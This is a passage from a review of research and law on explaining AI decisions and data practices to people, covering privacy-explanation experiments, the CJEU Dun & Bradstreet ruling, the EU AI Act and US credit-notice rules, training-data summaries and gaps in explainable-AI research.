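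Interviews are useful for finding out what an explanation should contain. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2023), in *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, held five focus groups with 30 people about systems that recommend products, homes and films. Participants wanted to know which of their data the system used, why the company collected them and how it protected them. A feature attribution could show which data mattered to a recommendation, but the company would have to explain separately why it collected the data and how it protected them. Participants also worried about receiving too much information, and many therefore wanted to ask for further details only when they needed them.

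One participant suggested a chart of the browsing history behind a recommendation and said, "If any system is transparent in this way, I will definitely trust the system." But nobody can know that before seeing the chart, and a person who found several years of medical searches in it might trust the system less. Most participants were students, all were aged 35 or under, and the facilitator had asked them what information they would like. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what information to offer people than of how many would read it.

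### Voice assistants and contact tracing

In *Ignorance is Bliss?*, Seymour and Such (2022) tested how descriptions of a voice assistant affected people's concerns about it. They analysed answers from 1,290 British owners of voice assistants, each of whom read about one fictional assistant. The assistant worked offline, used its maker's online services, or used both its maker's services and those of other companies. Every description explained how the assistant carried out a command. Each of the three assistants had eight versions of its description, which added information about reliability, privacy and security in every possible combination, or none.

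The privacy information included risks. For an assistant that used other companies' services, it explained that the provider stored recordings and used them to improve speech recognition, and that a mistake could send someone's card details to the wrong company. Participants then rated their concerns from 1 to 7. The table shows how much more likely participants thought a privacy breach was in the second condition of each pair.

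| First condition | Second condition | Increase in concern |
|---|---|---|
| Offline assistant | Maker's online services | 0.53 |
| Offline assistant | Other companies' services too | 0.61 |
| Privacy information | Reliability information | 0.66 |
| Privacy information | Security information | 0.61 |
| Privacy information | Only how the assistant works | No significant difference |

Seymour and Such conclude that privacy explanations relieved privacy concerns. Their comparisons support only the narrower conclusion that people worried less after reading about privacy than after reading about malfunctions or security risks. The most direct test of adding privacy information, in the last row, showed no significant benefit.

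The researchers suggest that privacy information might reassure people because the assistant's practices were less alarming than they expected, or simply because somebody had considered the risks. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody read about an otherwise identical assistant with worse privacy practices.

The comparisons between assistants are more informative because the assistants actually differed in where they sent data. People responded to at least some of these facts. They thought an incident such as fraud or burglary was more likely when the assistant used its maker's online services, and more likely still when it used other companies' services.

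The descriptions did not noticeably change how far people trusted a manufacturer to respect their wishes, which depended more on the brand of assistant they already owned. Some risks also made no lasting impression. A sixth of the participants read that a malicious app might copy another app's name to steal personal information, but nobody mentioned this in the answers the researchers analysed, where people explained the assistant in their own words. A bank could also disclose a risk without its customers noticing.

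Draper (2025), in *Digital Contact Tracing*, surveyed 101 US adults in June 2022 to find out whether explaining the privacy protections of a COVID-19 contact-tracing system increased trust. Google and Apple developed the system during the pandemic. It lets phones exchange changing codes over Bluetooth, so that apps can warn people who have been near an infected person, and it does not use GPS to track location. Some participants read that Google and Apple had released the app, while others read that the US government had.

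Of the 46 people who read the explanation, 16 (35 per cent) said they would trust the app, compared with 18 of the 55 (33 per cent) who read only a brief statement. People who understood the explanation better did not trust the app significantly more. But although 39 of the 46 said they possibly or definitely understood how the app protected their privacy, only 10 scored over 80 per cent on the comprehension questions. The study therefore provides little evidence about how trust changes when people actually understand a protection.

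The sample was also small, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall in trust of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 21. Draper found no clear evidence that the explanation raised trust, but the study doesn't rule out an effect.

### Explaining the strength of a protection

Differential privacy is harder to explain than a storage period because its protection is probabilistic. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tried to explain epsilon in a way that people could use to make decisions. They asked participants to imagine that their employer wanted to know whether they felt supported by their manager. In this scenario, the true answer was no, but the manager might retaliate against anyone who gave it.

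The company adds random noise to the number of "no" answers before showing it to the manager. In the worst case, the manager knows that everyone else will answer yes, so the true number is 1 if the employee answers honestly and 0 if she does not take part. The manager's best strategy is to suspect her whenever the reported number is above 0.5. With the standard kind of noise, the number of reports out of 100 that would make the manager suspect her is

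without her answer: x = 50 × e^(−ε/2)

with her answer: y = 100 − x

| ε | Reports that cast suspicion if she does not take part | Reports that cast suspicion if she answers honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

At ε = 0.5, an honest answer raises the chance of suspicion from 39 to 61 in 100. An employee can weigh that increase against her wish to report a bad manager.

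Nanayakkara and colleagues tested three explanations of privacy risk with 963 people. One gave the odds in words, another added a grid of icons, and the third showed five sample reports for each choice. People understood the risk better from the odds than from the sample reports. They were also more likely to feel they had enough information with the odds than with an existing explanation that did not mention the strength of the protection. But none of the explanations meaningfully increased people's confidence in their understanding.

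The researchers also asked whether people would answer honestly, and found signs of both effects. People became less willing to share as the protection weakened. The explanations for different values of ε differed only in their numbers, so people must have been responding to the strength of the protection. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that people can use such information.

People were also more willing to share after any of the three explanations than after the one that did not mention strength. This was true even of the sample reports, which people understood less well than the odds. Some of the increase may therefore have come from seeing more detail. The study did not test an equally detailed explanation with irrelevant information, so it is unclear how much of the increase this accounts for.

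### Explaining who can still see the data

People need to know when an organisation adds the noise, as well as how strong it is. Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Models Matter*, using a fictional charity that collects medical records for research. The table shows who might be able to see a patient's history under each arrangement.

| Who | Noise added before collection | Noise added only to published results |
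|---|---|---|
| People who view published charts | No | No |
| Hackers who break into the charity | No | Yes |
| Police with a court order | No | Yes |
| The charity's employees | No | Yes |
| Partner organisations | No | Yes |

A bank that trains its model with differential privacy usually still holds exact records, so Beth is in a similar position to a patient in the last column. People often expect more protection than this. In early interviews, two of the four people who saw diagrams of the weaker arrangement said it would protect them from hackers, although the diagrams showed that it would not.

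Smart and colleagues then surveyed 698 people and compared several explanations with the existing text that had worked best in earlier research. Explanations that included a label like the table raised scores by about one correct answer out of five. The researchers acknowledge that the label contained the answers to the questions, but patients also need that information before handing over medical records. How well people thought they understood was almost unrelated to their scores (a correlation of 0.085).

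People who read about the more protective arrangement had 70 per cent greater odds of giving a higher trust rating, and 46 per cent greater odds of agreeing to share records, than people who read about the weaker one. But they also answered about one fewer question correctly, often because they did not realise how much the arrangement protected. People can therefore trust a more protective arrangement more even when they misunderstand its details.

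Smart and colleagues also found that people trusted the charity more when the label came with a short description of how the noise worked. They suggest that people are sceptical of a promise if nobody tells them how the organisation will keep it. But the result could easily be due to chance. Of the seven explanations they compared with the existing text, this was the only one with a significant effect on trust, and the effect disappeared when they added a metaphor about disguising the data.

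None of the explanations significantly changed people's willingness to share their records. Smart and colleagues warn against judging an explanation by how many people it persuades. They hope that a patient worried about the police would refuse to share under the weaker arrangement, and an explanation that led to this refusal would have succeeded.

The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted a label to give priority to epsilon and other technical measures of privacy loss. These figures would help a regulator compare two banks, but a person sharing her data would learn more from the odds that someone could identify her answer and a list of who could still see her data.

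All these experiments tested how people respond to an explanation, not whether they can tell if it is true. Smart and colleagues point out that a label will mislead people if the organisation has set up differential privacy incorrectly or chosen too large an epsilon. A customer could not detect either mistake by reading the label.

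## Explanations and data disclosures in deployed systems

Researchers invented the notices in most of these experiments, so no company's money or reputation depended on their accuracy. A real disclosure can fail in four ways: a bank may tell Ana nothing, something false, something true that she can't understand, or something she understands but doesn't act on. Legislators have mostly tried to prevent companies from disclosing nothing. A dispute over an Austrian phone contract shows how hard it can be for a customer to prove that a disclosure is false.

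### A credit score in Vienna

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit scores. The customer, called CK in the judgment, asked how the company had reached its result. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what such a company has to explain.

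The Austrian data protection authority first ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK her score and added that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court held that this was too little for her to understand how the score came about. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new.

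CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose to her. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

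According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, yet she was refused on the basis of a profile that rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. She could see that something was wrong only because the explanation contradicted the decision. A false explanation that matched the refusal would have given her no such clue, so there was good reason to want a check.

### What the Court required

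The EU Court of Justice held in February 2025 that when a decision about someone is based solely on automated processing, the GDPR gives them a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Its main argument was that the explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR rights to contest the decision and give their own view of it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons.

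The Court did not adopt the expert's list as the standard for an explanation. A company must describe the process well enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how, even if its system is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

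A bank in the EU might satisfy its duty to explain with something close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling Ana that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. That statement could be accurate without revealing that the model relies on a proxy for sex. The right to an explanation is therefore more useful to someone contesting her own refusal than to someone who suspects a pattern of discrimination.

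Another part of the same GDPR article gives CK the right to see her personal data, and so to correct them. The Court treated the profile that led to her refusal as something she could obtain under this right, and the reason it differed from the result she had been given as part of the explanation of the logic. The article also entitles people to know why an organisation is processing their data and who receives them. A single request can therefore cover both an explanation of the model and much of the information about data practices that researchers usually study separately.

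### Trade secrets and other people's data

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, instead of simply refusing to disclose it. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case, and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

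The same procedure applies when an explanation contains other people's data. Suppose Ana suspects that her bank gave her fewer points than other applicants with the same income and debts. To disprove this, the bank might have to produce the record of another applicant, Beth. A judge could compare the two files and tell Ana whether the bank had treated her consistently, without showing her Beth's finances. This protects third parties, but Ana could still expose her own details if she later shares an explanation from which others can recover them.

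It also moves the work of checking from the customer to an institution that can demand the model and the records. This is sensible, because Ana could not test whether the bank's account is true, however plainly it was written. The drawback is delay. More than five years after the federal court ruled for CK, her case went back to Vienna, where judges still had to decide what the company must disclose. One lawsuit also cannot show how often companies give false explanations, or how many customers give up before reaching a court.

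### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply when a bank's loan officers make a real decision of their own. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is broader. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring systems. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

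It is not entirely clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act takes effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for systems such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions that were neither already in force nor postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. On paper, the right has therefore applied since that date.

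Article 86 of the AI Act may give people very little in practice before December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, also exempts operators from the Act if their high-risk system is in service before the postponed rules start, unless its design changes significantly from that date on. On a literal reading, a private bank that installed its model in 2025 and never redesigned it would owe nobody an explanation under Article 86, even in 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. Anyone refused a loan in the meantime has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

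*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the reasoning in CK's case should also apply to Article 86, since both laws give people information so that they can use other rights. BEUC wants explanations to cover the system's purpose and the specific personal data used, and to be full enough for a person to notice, for example, that nobody effectively supervised the system. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse a request.

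These proposals come from a campaigning group and go further than the article, which doesn't mention training data, for instance. BEUC's practical point is stronger. The Act lets people complain to a national supervisor, but a person who receives only a vague explanation won't know whether she has grounds to complain. She may also have trouble finding the supervisor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which reviewed progress after the Omnibus, found that only five countries had notified the Commission of a contact point without reservations, and three more had done so provisionally. Since July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective claims under the Act.

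### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. Official sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, but a lender using a complicated model may refuse someone for a reason that is not on the list. The CFPB (2023), the federal regulator of consumer finance, told lenders using AI that they could rely on the checklist only if its reasons accurately and specifically identified why they had refused credit. If a lender refused an applicant because the model counted a recent job change against her, for example, it could not tick "insufficient income" instead.

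The CFPB withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents it had issued since 2011. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* includes a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2023 circular among the documents affected.

The duty survived the withdrawal because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements the Act. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, lenders must still disclose the specific principal reasons for a decision, even when their technology is too opaque to understand. Lenders now have less official guidance on what counts as specific. They also still have to choose whom to compare an applicant with, and that choice can change the main reason, as it did for Ana. An official checking her notice would need to know which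 comparison the bank had made.

A larger change came in April 2026, when the bureau amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists three areas that the new rule addresses, and refusal notices are not among them. One of the three is disparate impact, the doctrine that a policy can be discriminatory because of its effects, even unintended ones. The bureau now holds that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims.

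In the earlier postcode example, the bank approved 60 per cent of one ethnic group and 20 per cent of another. Under the bureau's reading, that gap alone would not break the Act. A rejected applicant would still receive a notice naming her postcode as the reason, but the notice would be less useful for bringing a discrimination claim. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may disagree with the bureau.

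### Sensitive data for bias audits

To find a gap between ethnic groups, an auditor has to know each applicant's ethnicity. In the EU, ethnicity, religion and health are special categories of personal data, which organisations may not normally process. A rule meant to protect minorities from misuse of their data can therefore prevent a bank from discovering that it treats them worse. Sex and age are outside these categories, so the obstacle is greatest for race, religion and disability.

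The original AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them, use sensitive data to look for bias. If a bank bought its credit model from a software company, the software company could rely on this exception, but the bank, which dealt with the applicants, could not.

The Omnibus filled the gap with a new Article 4a. It extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. For this second group the suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone who uses the permission must meet the same conditions:

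- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
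- Its records state why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The processing must also be "strictly necessary". According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for that standard, a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards in January 2026.

Two of the conditions make audits harder. If only the bank may access the data, universities and campaign groups cannot examine the applicants' records, and the public has to rely on the bank's own calculation. If the bank deletes the data after correcting a bias, it has to collect them again to learn whether the correction lasted. But both conditions also reduce the risk of leaks, which is greatest for the small groups that are most important to study in an audit.

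The bank could protect applicants further by letting them randomise their answers, as in local differential privacy. At ε = 1, each person reports their true group with 73 per cent probability. If the two groups are equally large, true approval rates of 60 and 20 per cent then appear as 49.2 and 30.8 per cent, a gap of only 18.4 points. An auditor who knows how the answers were randomised can divide this gap by 0.73 − 0.27, or 0.46, and recover the true gap of 40 points without knowing anyone's ethnicity for certain. The division also magnifies random error, so the bank would need nearly five times as many applicants for an equally reliable estimate, and a small minority group may not have that many.

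Providers of high-risk systems such as credit scoring will have to examine their data for bias from December 2027. For everyone else, Article 4a permits this but states that it creates no obligation, so a bank that would rather not know about a gap can choose not to look for one.

### Summaries of training data

Legislators have begun to require general information about training data as well as explanations of individual decisions. Under the AI Act, companies that have released a general-purpose model in the EU since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template groups the content by source, such as public data sets, licensed data, pages collected from the web, users' data and synthetic data. Large companies must also list the web domains that supplied the most content. Companies have until August 2027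 to publish summaries for older models. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, when they were collected and whether they include personal information.

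A user can learn from such a summary that a company trains on its users' conversations, but not whether it used hers. These documents are more useful to publishers, researchers and regulators than to individual users. Serving those groups is a reasonable aim, but even a complete summary may not answer a user's main question.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades how much the developers of large AI models disclose. In its 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average fell partly because the index added questions and companies, so the drop does not prove that each developer became more secretive. Developers also get credit for disclosing a practice whether or not it is good for users.

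### Privacy policies and app labels

Privacy policies contain some of the information that the training summaries leave out, but chatbot users have to search for it. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues analysed the policies of six American developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in their training data. The policies often lacked essential information about the companies' practices.

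King and colleagues studied the companies' written policies, which can be out of date or wrong, so their findings may not match what the companies do. Checking this would require access to the companies' training systems, which outside researchers do not have.

Phone apps are easier to check because researchers can record the data they send. Since late 2020, Apple has required developers to label what data their apps collect and why. For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch, Wessels and colleagues opened 1,687 apps on test phones, recorded the traffic and compared it with the labels. At least 276 apps, about one in six, sent data that their labels did not declare.

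The true figure is probably higher because the researchers did not tap or type anything in the apps, so they could not have seen data that an app sends only after someone logs in or makes a purchase. The test does not show whether developers lied or made mistakes, though the label is wrong for users in either case. Some developers may not have known what the advertising software in their own apps was collecting.

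### A dashboard in use

Google's My Activity page lets people see and delete the searches, videos and other activity that Google has stored about them. It gives them their own records instead of a general description, which should make it harder to ignore. In 2021 Farke, Balash and colleagues surveyed 153 people who looked at the page, for a paper called *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*

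Most participants already knew that Google collected data about them, but the amount and detail surprised them. Even so, after looking through their records, they tended to be less concerned about the collection and to see more benefit in it. Only a quarter said they would change any settings or behaviour.

Some people may have reasonably concluded that the records were useful and that they could delete them whenever they liked. Others may have been reassured by the openness of Google's dashboard itself. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody saw an equally open dashboard from a company with worse practices. It does count against the idea that people would object to data collection if they could see it.

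The table shows which of the four possible failures each piece of evidence can detect.

| Evidence | Does a disclosure exist? | Is it accurate? | Do people understand it? | Do they act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK's case | Yes, but inadequate | Disputed in court | Courts judged whether she could | She sued |
| Transparency index | Measured | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chatbot privacy policies | Measured, with gaps | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
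| App privacy labels | Measured | Measured from app traffic | Not tested | Not tested |
| My Activity survey | Yes | Not tested | Reactions only | Intentions only |

Companies need to make sure a privacy label is accurate before they make it clearer. If an app's label says it doesn't share users' location, but the app secretly sends that location to advertisers, a clearer label will mislead more people. A company that tested only how well customers understood the label would count that as an improvement.

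## What the research covers and why data practices get less attention

Researchers in explainable AI have written far more about how models produce outputs than about what organisations do with people's data. Reviews of the literature show this imbalance, but each review includes only papers that matched its search terms. Someone who searches for "explainable AI" will miss a study of privacy notices that never uses the phrase.

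### How often researchers involve people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large research database. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, excluding reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. They read these and concluded that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had tested an explanation with people.

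The true figure is probably higher. The search required "human" or "user" to come just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", so it missed abstracts that mentioned only a "user study" or "participants". *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) searched for those terms and found 97 papers with user studies at nine conferences over five years. That is three-quarters of the number Suh and colleagues found in the whole database.

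Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, of which one in five tested explanations with users. That is nearly 30 times their own figure. Leading conferences may not be typical of the field, so the overall share is uncertain. By either count, most researchers who propose or use an explanation method do not check whether it helps anyone.

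Some of the tests that do involve people are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the system explainable.

### Vague claims about fairness

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues examined what researchers claim explanations can do for fairness. In September 2022, they searched Scopus and a preprint archive for work published since 2016 and found 1,003 records. They kept 122 and added more by following citations, which brought the total to 175 articles. They marked the claims in each article and sorted them into seven groups. The table pairs each claim with one of their objections.

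| Claim about explanations | Objection |
|---|---|
| They make AI fairer, in some unspecified way | A model can be fully transparent and still unfair |
| They let people check a model for unfairness | A low score for a sensitive input does not guarantee equal approval rates |
| They show where unfairness comes from | The answer depends on unstated assumptions about what is unfair |
| They help people remove unfairness | Ignoring a sensitive input can make a model worse for a disadvantaged group |
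| They help people judge whether a system is fair | Companies can manipulate explanations to hide unfairness |
| They make a system seem fairer | People may then accept an unfair system |
| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common explanations are unreliable signs of unfair outcomes |

The first claim is the vaguest, yet 17 of the articles support it and only two criticise it. One widely cited survey describes explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness in ML models". Writers who make such claims often treat fairness as a single property. Deck and colleagues suggest some also assume that anyone who understands a model can correct it.

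At Ana's bank, the claim that "explanations make lending fairer" could mean that attributions help developers find the inputs behind a gap in approval rates, or that a counterfactual helps Ana contest her refusal. Either could be true without the other, so Deck and colleagues want researchers to state which explanation method they mean, which kind of fairness it serves, how it does so and who benefits.

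Researchers disagree most about whether explanations help people judge fairness. Nearly 50 articles support the claim that they do and about 40 criticise it, with some doing both. By contrast, about 60 support the claim that explanations let people check a model for unfairness, and only 10 criticise it.

Six of the seven claims are about what people can do or what they think, but only 29 of the 175 articles studied people. Eighty-four tested models on data and 76 made conceptual arguments, with some articles using more than one approach. The reviewers stopped collecting records in 2022, so these counts leave out more recent experiments.

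### Privacy as something explanations leak

Reviews of privacy in explainable AI mostly concern attacks. Allana and colleagues asked three questions of the 57 articles they selected: what private information explanations reveal, how researchers have tried to prevent this, and what a privacy-preserving explanation should be like. They mention in their introduction that explanations can make users more aware of privacy and help them make choices about their data, but none of their questions covers that benefit.

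Rong and colleagues sorted the 97 papers they reviewed into four categories by what the researchers had measured: trust, understanding, usability, and how well people and AI performed together. Trust appeared in 31 papers. Fairness had no category of its own, but the reviewers listed 15 papers under usability that examined whether explanations help people detect unwanted behaviour, such as discrimination. No category covered whether people understood what happened to their data.

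Ferry and colleagues reviewed research on each pairing of fairness, interpretability and privacy, mainly for classification models. They found that researchers had mostly studied the three separately. Their review doesn't cover trust, and Rong and colleagues' review covers trust but not privacy, so neither can show whether protecting people's data makes them trust a system more.

In *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) compared a wider range of topics. In May 2023 they searched four conferences for papers containing "human-centered AI", "ethical AI" or "responsible AI". They kept 164 papers and drew the themes from them instead of choosing themes in advance. Governance, fairness and explainability received the most attention, and privacy, security and human flourishing received less.

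Two conferences that specialise in the ethics of AI rarely published papers on privacy, while two older conferences on how people use computers covered a broader range of topics. Tahaei and colleagues also cite evidence that ordinary users may care more about safety and privacy than about fairness. If so, researchers' priorities differ from those of the people they hope to help.

### How large the gap is

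Ma (2024) identifies the research gap most directly in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of studies with people. Ma writes that explanations could help users check how a system treats their private data, and that explanations of training data could help reveal bias, but found little empirical research on either use.

Of the 29 example studies in the survey's table, only two explained the training data to people. Anik and Bunt tested data-centric explanations, and the other study showed people how the data were distributed. The table has columns for measures such as trust, perceived fairness and mental effort, but none for privacy.

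The survey appeared in October 2024, but Ma wrote it in May 2022, so it leaves out later work, including the experiments by Nanayakkara, Smart and their colleagues on explaining differential privacy.

A more recent review, *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), covers explanations at every stage of building and running a machine learning system. The reviewers selected 219 peer-reviewed papers from a Google Scholar search of work from 2020 to 2025. They defined explainability broadly enough to include how developers handle data, and wrote that explanations of data sharing should make clear why someone needs the data and how they will use it.

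Even so, the reviewers classified none of the 16 data management papers as being about telling users what happens to their data. Four assessed the privacy risks of explanations, seven tried to make explanations safer, and five dealt with sharing data securely or with federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a model together without pooling their records.

Researchers know more about such disclosures than these reviews show. Researchers in usable privacy, the field that studies whether people can understand and use privacy protections, have long tested notices, labels and dashboards. For example, the survey of people who looked at Google's My Activity page examined how users view data collection. Rong and colleagues would have excluded it because they required each study to use an explainable model or technique. Tahaei and colleagues would have found it only if it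 contained one of their three search phrases and appeared at one of the four conferences they searched.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) notes a similar division. The review selected 100 articles on user studies from eight databases and coded how researchers defined, designed and measured explainability. It points out that research focused on AI overlooks explanations in older systems, such as warnings that an email may be a phishing attempt.

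Part of the gap therefore exists because two fields use different words for related problems. A fairer count would require searching for "privacy notice", "privacy label" and "dashboard" as well as "explanation", then recording which studies concern AI and which tested people's understanding. None of these reviews did that, so they cannot show how much of the gap would remain.

Studies of ordinary privacy notices would fill only part of this gap. A customer may know that a bank stores her application but not whether the bank will train a model on it, or whether deleting it later would remove its influence on the model. Researchers also need to learn how the two kinds of information work together. Seymour and Such's experiment with voice assistants is a rare study that combined them.

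### Explaining training data to developers

One branch of explainable AI does study training data in detail, but mostly for developers. Training data attribution measures how much a particular training record affected a model's answer. In principle, Ana's bank could train its model once with Beth's record and once without it, then compare the model's error on another customer's case:

influence of Beth's record = error without Beth − error with Beth

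If leaving Beth out raises the error from 0.30 to 0.32, her record scores 0.02, which means it helped the model. To score all 200,000 records this way, the bank would have to retrain the model 200,000 times, so researchers have concentrated on faster approximations. The formula also requires the correct outcome of the case, which the bank never learns for people it refuses.

For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed 10 people who worked with AI in areas such as health care and recruitment, six as developers and four as users. The developers considered data the most important influence on a model's performance and spent much of their time checking and correcting it. Two of the users did not know what data their tools had learned from. A third, a doctor, was curious about the data but had no time to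 look into it. None of the interviewees used training data attribution.

In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, a second paper based on these interviews, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) identified developers as the main people who would benefit from the method. They then surveyed 31 developers, who generally preferred information about groups of records to information about single records. The researchers knew of no earlier study in this area that had asked actual users what they needed.

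These results are useful for designing developers' tools, but they provide little evidence about what Ana would want. The interviewers used their own contacts to recruit participants, who all worked with AI, and the survey included only developers. Neither the interviews nor the survey asked people who had been refused a loan or a job by an AI system.

Even a perfect attribution would not tell Ana how the bank obtains and uses data, and neither would seeing Beth's past case.

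### Possible causes

Reviewers have documented several habits that could explain why data practices get less attention, but they have not shown that these habits are the cause. Other proposed causes are conjectures.

Researchers' best-documented habit is to favor tests that need only a computer and a public data set. Nearly half the fairness articles that Deck and colleagues reviewed included such tests, and Ma reports that most experiments with people also use public data. With the Adult census data, a researcher can train a model, explain its outputs and measure fidelity without recruiting participants. But the data set is not tied to a company, so there are no customers, storage periods or sales to third parties to explain. Nguyen and colleagues similarly blame a focus on technical and mathematical solutions for the neglect of users' needs. These habits plausibly steer researchers away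 from data practices, but the reviews do not test this.

Rong and colleagues note that evaluations with people cost more than automatic ones. This helps explain why there are so few, but not why researchers chose to measure trust instead of people's understanding of data use. Experiments on notices may even be cheaper, since they do not need a working model. Seymour and Such, for example, tested 24 descriptions of fictional voice assistants without building any.

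How reviewers define explainable AI also affects what they count. Deck and colleagues define it as anything that makes a system's functioning clear or easy to understand. A reviewer who uses that definition, or DARPA's, may reasonably exclude a notice about who receives customers' data. But definitions can't fully explain why data practices get less attention. Ma counted information about training data as an explanation, and *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* included data handling, yet both found little research aimed at informing users about their data.

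Missing records may also be a cause, though this is more speculative. A company that has bought, copied and combined data for years may be unable to tell users accurately where the data came from. Researchers could still test invented accounts, as they do in most experiments on notices. Missing records are therefore more likely to explain why companies' disclosures are poor than why there are few experiments.

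Commercial secrecy could hinder research more directly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index documents this secrecy, but its effect on what researchers study is conjecture. When a model is secret, researchers can train a similar one on public data, but they can't recreate what a bank does with its customers' files. Companies may also not want to help. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by John-Mathews which suggests that companies have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to expose unfairness, because it attracts fewer complaints. The same incentive could apply to disclosures about data, although the experiment did not test them.

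Researchers may also see data notices as a matter for lawyers, because the law requires them. This too is conjecture, and a legal duty can attract researchers. Rong and colleagues found that user studies of explainable AI often cite the GDPR because of the debate over the right to an explanation. If the legal duty to provide notices has discouraged researchers from studying them, the reason may be that companies have long written notices to satisfy regulators rather than inform readers.

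Finally, users may not ask about data practices. *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users' Perspective* found that people do not naturally accept explanations in everyday applications. That finding is about AI explanations in general, so it does not show why data practices get less attention than outputs. People are also unlikely to ask about a use of their data that they have never heard of.
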